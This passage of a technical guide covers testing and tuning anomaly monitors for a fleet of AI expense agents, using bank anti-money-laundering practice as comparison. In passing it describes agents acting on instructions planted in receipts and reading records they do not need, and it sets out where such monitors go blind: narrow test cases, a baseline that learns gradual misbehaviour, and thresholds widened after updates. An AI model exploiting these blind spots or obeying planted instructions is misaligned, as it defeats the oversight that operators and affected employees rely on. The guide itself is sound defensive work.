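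Google's detection runs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down. However, a finding may arrive after the harm, as with Microsoft's offline detections. An application can compare the finding's severity and probability with its own thresholds, then block later tool calls or halt a later turn.

Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. *TrajAD* proposes returning the agent to the point just before its error and letting it retry from there, which avoids restarting the whole task. This could work for a draft report or a file with a backup. But if the error came from an instruction planted in a receipt, the agent might read the same instruction again. The company would first have to remove the receipt from the batch and check whether any other agents had opened it.

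## Testing the threshold and updating the baseline

Before the company lets its monitor restrict or stop agents, it should test the monitor on live sessions. The company can measure the false alarm rate within days. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because bad sessions are rare and the ones the monitor misses go unnoticed. Both rates can change whenever the company updates its agents.

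### The silent trial

Banks face a similar problem with software that looks for money laundering. The Central Bank of the UAE, in *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), advises them to test new rules on past transactions before using them. The company can likewise score last month's sessions and count the alerts. But old logs describe old versions of the agents, and they can't reveal that a live log arrives late or lacks a field. A live trial should follow, in this order:

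1. Run the monitor silently. It scores every live session, but its alerts go to a separate list and trigger no response.
2. Count the alerts and read them, so that any about bad sessions do not count as false.
3. Insert sessions with known misbehaviour and see how many the monitor catches.
4. Switch the alerts on, first for reviewers and later for automatic responses.

Permission limits, spending caps and any older monitor stay on throughout.

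By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.4% takes at least 750 independent harmless sessions without an alert, or about 37,500 for a limit of 0.008%. But a good threshold can easily fail this test. If the true rate were 0.2%, half the 0.4% limit, 750 sessions would still produce at least one alert 78% of the time. The company can allow a few false alerts if it runs a longer trial.

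| False alerts allowed | Sessions needed for 0.4% | Sessions needed for 0.008% | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 37,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 1,190 | 59,300 | 31% |
| 3 | 1,940 | 96,900 | 46% |
| 10 | 4,240 | 212,000 | 77% |

The company has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it kept extending the trial until the numbers looked good, a bad threshold would have several chances to pass.

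The 95% is also a choice. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends being able to vary the confidence level in small early trials of medical treatments. If α is the accepted chance of passing a threshold whose false alarm rate is exactly f, the number of sessions needed without an alert is:

n = ln(1/α) / f

At a limit of 0.4%, that is about 400 sessions for 80% confidence and 1,150 for 99%. The company might accept 80% for alerts that only go to reviewers but require 99% for alerts that stop agents.

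The fleet runs 750 sessions in less than two hours, but they would all come from a single morning. A 14-day trial would include weekends and a full agent lifetime, and would show whether false alerts cluster. If false alerts were independent and averaged 40 a day, nearly every daily total would fall between about 27 and 53. Daily totals ranging from 10 to 120 would mean that the sessions were far from independent and that the table's estimates were too optimistic.

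The fleet as a whole can also pass the test while one peer group has far too many false alerts, so the company should test each group separately. The 20 expense agents need a day and a half to run 750 sessions, but would need 75 days to run 37,500. The company would replace each agent about five times in that period, so a false-alert rate of 0.008% is practically untestable for a single group.

### Inserting known misbehaviour

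The company can test detection by giving a test agent fake employee records and a disconnected payment system, then having it do things an expense agent should not do. These sessions pass through the same logs and software as real ones, so they also test whether an alert reaches anyone.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, ran a related check for its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). It rebuilt banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended. This kind of test can expose errors that managers may not notice from summary figures, such as a wrongly entered threshold or a mislabelled data field.

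Suppose the monitor catches 16 of 20 inserted sessions. The best estimate of its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

Inserted cases only measure detection of the kinds of misbehaviour the tester thought of, so inserting more of them cannot correct for a poor choice of cases. If all 200 involved reading too many records, the 80% would apply only to that kind of misbehaviour. Suppose half of the real bad sessions involve reading too many records and the other half are payments for forged receipts, which the monitor's features cannot detect. The monitor would detect only 40% of real bad sessions, and another 1,000 test sessions with too many record reads would only make the misleading 80% more precise.

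A tester who knows the monitor's features is likely to think of misbehaviour that changes those features. The company should ask somebody else to design some of the test cases, and report the detection rate for each type of misbehaviour instead of one average. The HKMA similarly found that independent teams can spot weaknesses that a system's developers and users overlook.

After switching the alerts on, the company can keep inserting a few test cases, because it needs alerts with known answers to measure reviewers' accuracy. But two inserted cases that trigger alerts each day would raise the share of alerts that deserve attention from 2% to nearly 7%. If people miss more when real cases are very rare, reviewers would do better in this test than in ordinary work. The company should also keep the inserted sessions out of the baseline.

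### The sessions nobody labels

Once alerts are on, reviewers label only the sessions the monitor flags. The fleet has about 100 bad sessions over 100 days, so a monitor with an 80% detection rate would leave the company with records of 80 bad sessions, all of them caught. A monitor that caught only ten would also appear to have missed none. Card issuers can use customers' reports to correct this bias, but agent operators may have no such reports.

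The same bias affects tuning. If the company adjusts the monitor to fit its labels, the monitor will get better at finding the kinds of misbehaviour it already finds. The remedy is for reviewers to also read a random sample of sessions from below the threshold.

Banks use a similar method when they monitor for money laundering. The CBUAE describes above-the-line and below-the-line testing, in which a bank raises and lowers a rule's threshold in a test environment and measures the resulting output. The threshold may be too low if investigators find that nearly all the alerts just above it are false, and it is too high if they find many suspicious transactions just below it.

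U.S. Bank, a large American bank, did such tests and ignored the results. It limited the alerts from its monitoring software to the number its staff could handle, and as late as 2012 it had about 30 investigators. From 2007, it also had investigators read a sample of cases from just below the alert thresholds. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to such a report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

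A later review of part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million, though the alert limits did not cause all of the delays. FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million.

The invented company also sets its threshold by the number of alerts its reviewers can read. In the earlier ranking example, reading the sessions ranked 41 to 80 costs more than it saves, so the limit of 40 is reasonable. If half of those sessions were bad, each review would avert $2,500, and the company should hire more reviewers that week. A review budget is defensible only as long as somebody keeps checking what lies below it. (A bank with a legal duty to report also has less freedom than the company to decide that a review isn't worth its cost.)

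### Estimating the misses

U.S. Bank sampled only activity just below its limits, so its 50% figure does not measure the share of all suspicious activity that it missed. In the fleet, the 40 sessions a day just below the threshold contain 0.04 bad ones on average, and the 9,920 further below it contain 0.16. A test near the threshold would therefore not find four-fifths of the missed bad sessions.

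The company can sample both areas and scale up the results:

estimated misses = bad sessions found × sessions in the area / sessions checked

Suppose that reviewers check ten sessions a day from each area for 14 days and find one bad session near the threshold.

| Rank of session | Sessions in 14 days | Checked | Bad sessions found | Estimated misses | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 80 | 560 | 140 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
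| Below 80 | 138,880 | 140 | 0 | 0 | About 3,000 |

The monitor catches about 11 bad sessions in the same period. If it missed four, its detection rate would be 11 out of 15, or 73%. But the lower area could contain up to 3,000 more missed sessions, which would put the rate below 1%. The company would have spent half its review budget for two weeks and learned almost nothing about the monitor's overall detection rate.

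To show that the lower area contains fewer than one bad session a day, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 sessions and find no bad ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person more than four years.

Even those figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were detected, and recommends checking how thorough the search was. If reviewers recognise 85% of bad sessions, the upper limit rises from 3,000 to about 3,500.

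The company can find misses with fewer reviews by sampling sessions that one stage flagged and another dismissed. HKMA describes a bank whose machine-learning model closes low-risk alerts automatically. Staff check a sample of these alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage closed wrongly. In the two-stage example, the language model dismisses about 95 sessions a day, of which an average of 0.09 are bad. This is roughly one in 1,050, compared with one in 99,000 among the sessions that the statistical pass never flagged. But this sample would reveal only the language model's mistakes.

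### Running two thresholds side by side

When the company wants to change a threshold that is already in use, it can run the old and new ones together. Microsoft Sentinel has this built in for its anomaly rules. According to Microsoft, the steps are:

1. Duplicate the original rule, which the operator cannot edit.
2. Change the threshold in the copy and enable it. The copy runs in a test mode called Flighting while the original stays in Production.
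3. Query the results of both rules together and compare them.
4. Switch the copy to Production if its results are better. Sentinel then moves the original to Flighting.

An operator can make only one customised copy of each Sentinel anomaly rule, so it has to try alternatives one at a time. These trials don't have to add to reviewers' work because, according to Microsoft, the rules record anomalies in a table and don't generate alerts themselves.

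Sentinel also gives the reason for each anomaly, which helps the operator decide what to adjust. In one of Microsoft's examples, a device had 66 failed logins in 24 hours and none in the previous 21 days. For an agent, the operator should also check how many of those 21 days the agent existed, because a count of zero means much less if the agent started yesterday.

If both thresholds use the same score, the higher one only removes some of the lower one's alerts, so reviewers can compare the two by examining just the removed alerts. Suppose the company considers keeping its top ten daily alerts and dropping those ranked 11 to 40. The dropped alerts contain an average of 0.2 bad sessions a day. Microsoft's instructions for judging a rule use a sample of anomalies from the last 24 hours. In a one-day comparison, there would be an 82% chance that all 30 dropped alerts were false, and raising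 the threshold would appear to miss no additional bad sessions. Over 14 days, that chance falls to 6%.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, prefers testing a new system on historical data to running it in parallel with the old one. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* calls parallel running an artefact of less advanced testing. The Group's preference makes sense for a bank with years of investigated cases, but less sense for a fleet with about 11 true alerts a fortnight, where the historical sessions come from agents that no longer exist.

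The group also argues that a new system should not have to reproduce all the old one's alerts, because many of those had little value. This applies to agents as well. The company should look closely at any confirmed bad session that the new threshold misses, and have reviewers judge a sample of the alerts that only the new threshold raises.

### Telling drift from misbehaviour

A model update can suddenly make a well-tested threshold wrong. Suppose the expense agents read an average of six employee records per session, with a standard deviation of two, and the monitor raises an alert at 2.65 standard deviations above the average. After an update, the agents average nine records. If the counts are roughly normal, about 12% of harmless sessions now exceed the old threshold, and the monitor raises about 60 false alerts a day for the group instead of two.

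This could be drift, meaning a lasting but harmless change in how the agents work, or the update could have made them misbehave. The company should first check whether the whole peer group has changed. If all 20 agents have, the change has a shared cause, but it could still be misbehaviour. Updating only ten agents at first gives a better comparison, because a quarter-end rush would affect all 20, while an effect of the update would appear only in those ten.

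Next, the company can run the old and new versions several times each on a fixed set of perhaps 50 past batches of claims, with all their receipts. If the new version reads nine records where the old one read six, the update caused the change. If both read six, the reviewer should look for something new in the live work, such as a different kind of claim or a document that all the agents have opened.

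Replays identify the cause of a change, but somebody has to read a few of the replayed sessions to judge whether the change is acceptable. The new model might be reading more records for a good reason, such as looking up each claimant's manager to confirm an approval, or it might be collecting details that no claim requires.

If the change is harmless, the company can raise the threshold for a stated period while it collects new sessions. Raising it from 11.3 to 14.3 records would bring the updated agents back to about two false alerts a day. But the higher threshold should apply only to updated agents. If a planted instruction added eight reads to a session, an agent that still averages six reads would exceed the old threshold 91% of the time but the higher one only 44%.

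Twenty updated agents complete 750 sessions in a day and a half, so the wider threshold could expire after two days. It should expire automatically, because nobody will complain if the monitor raises too few alerts. Until then, the company could lower the agents' payment limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests similar precautions, such as limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely, when a bank urgently needs the model before validating it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, but this advice would suit them too.

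The banks in HKMA's review reviewed their monitoring every 12 to 24 months, which would be far too slow for agents that last 14 days. Some also held extra reviews after a surge in alerts or a change in products, and an agent update is a similar trigger. To keep these reviews short, the company could follow the Wolfsberg Group's proposal to validate a core model fully and then test only the changes in each later version.

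An update can also stop alerts from firing. In earlier inspections, HKMA found that a few banks had overlooked critical data when changing their core systems, which could leave long gaps in monitoring. If an update renamed the expense agent's tool for reading records, the monitor might count zero reads in every session.

### When the baseline learns misbehaviour

A baseline that never changes goes out of date, so many monitors keep updating it from recent sessions. But if an agent's behaviour gets worse gradually, the baseline can move with it, so that no single session looks unusual. This can happen by accident, for example if a fault in the agent's memory causes it to read more and more files it does not need.

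One defence is to delay updates, for example by admitting sessions to the baseline only after seven days. If somebody discovers a problem within that week, the company can exclude the affected sessions. The drawback is that harmless changes look unusual for longer. If the expense agents' average legitimately rose from six records to seven, they would raise about eight false alerts a day instead of two. That would add about 40 alerts over the seven days, or one day's review budget. An individual agent's baseline would also be a week behind for half its life, so delays suit group baselines better.

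The company can also vet the sessions it learns from. The easiest way is to admit every session that raised no alert, but this removes the highest-scoring harmless sessions, so the next threshold will be lower. If the company resets the threshold to the top 0.4% of the remaining scores each time, the false alarm rate rises to about 0.8% after the first update and 2% after the fourth. At 2%, the whole fleet would produce 200 false alerts a day. To prevent this, the company should put sessions back into the baseline once reviewers have cleared them.

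Vetting cannot remove misbehaviour that the monitor and the reviewers both missed, so the company also needs its fixed reference baseline, which it compares with each peer group's average once a day. If the fleet has 20 peer groups and each has a harmless update every 14 days, the comparison would raise one or two false alerts a day, provided somebody approves each change promptly. But one agent's gradual change may barely move its group's average, so the company should also occasionally compare each agent's own average with the reference.

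### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts jump in one peer group after an update | Drift, or a fault in the update | Compare updated agents with those not yet updated, then replay fixed tasks |
| Alerts jump in many groups at once | A busy period, a logging change or a shared harmful document | Check the date and the log fields, and list the documents the flagged sessions have in common |
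| Alerts almost stop | Missing log data, a failed monitor or a threshold left too wide | Compare the number of sessions scored with the number run, and insert a known bad session |
| One agent is far from its peers | Different work, or misbehaviour | Compare its tasks with theirs and read several of its sessions |
| An agent's scores return to normal but its behaviour does not | The baseline has learned the new behaviour | Compare the agent with the fixed reference |
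| False alerts rise after each baseline update | The baseline leaves out alerts that reviewers cleared | Put the cleared sessions back and recalculate the threshold |
| The monitor catches inserted cases but harm comes to light elsewhere | The test cases are too narrow | Add the missed type of case and sample below the threshold |
| Reviewers find many bad sessions just below the threshold | The threshold is too high, or there are too few reviewers | Apply the cost rule to those sessions |
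| Reviewers dismiss inserted cases | Fatigue, or too little information in the alert | Compare results early and late in a shift, and ask what information was missing |
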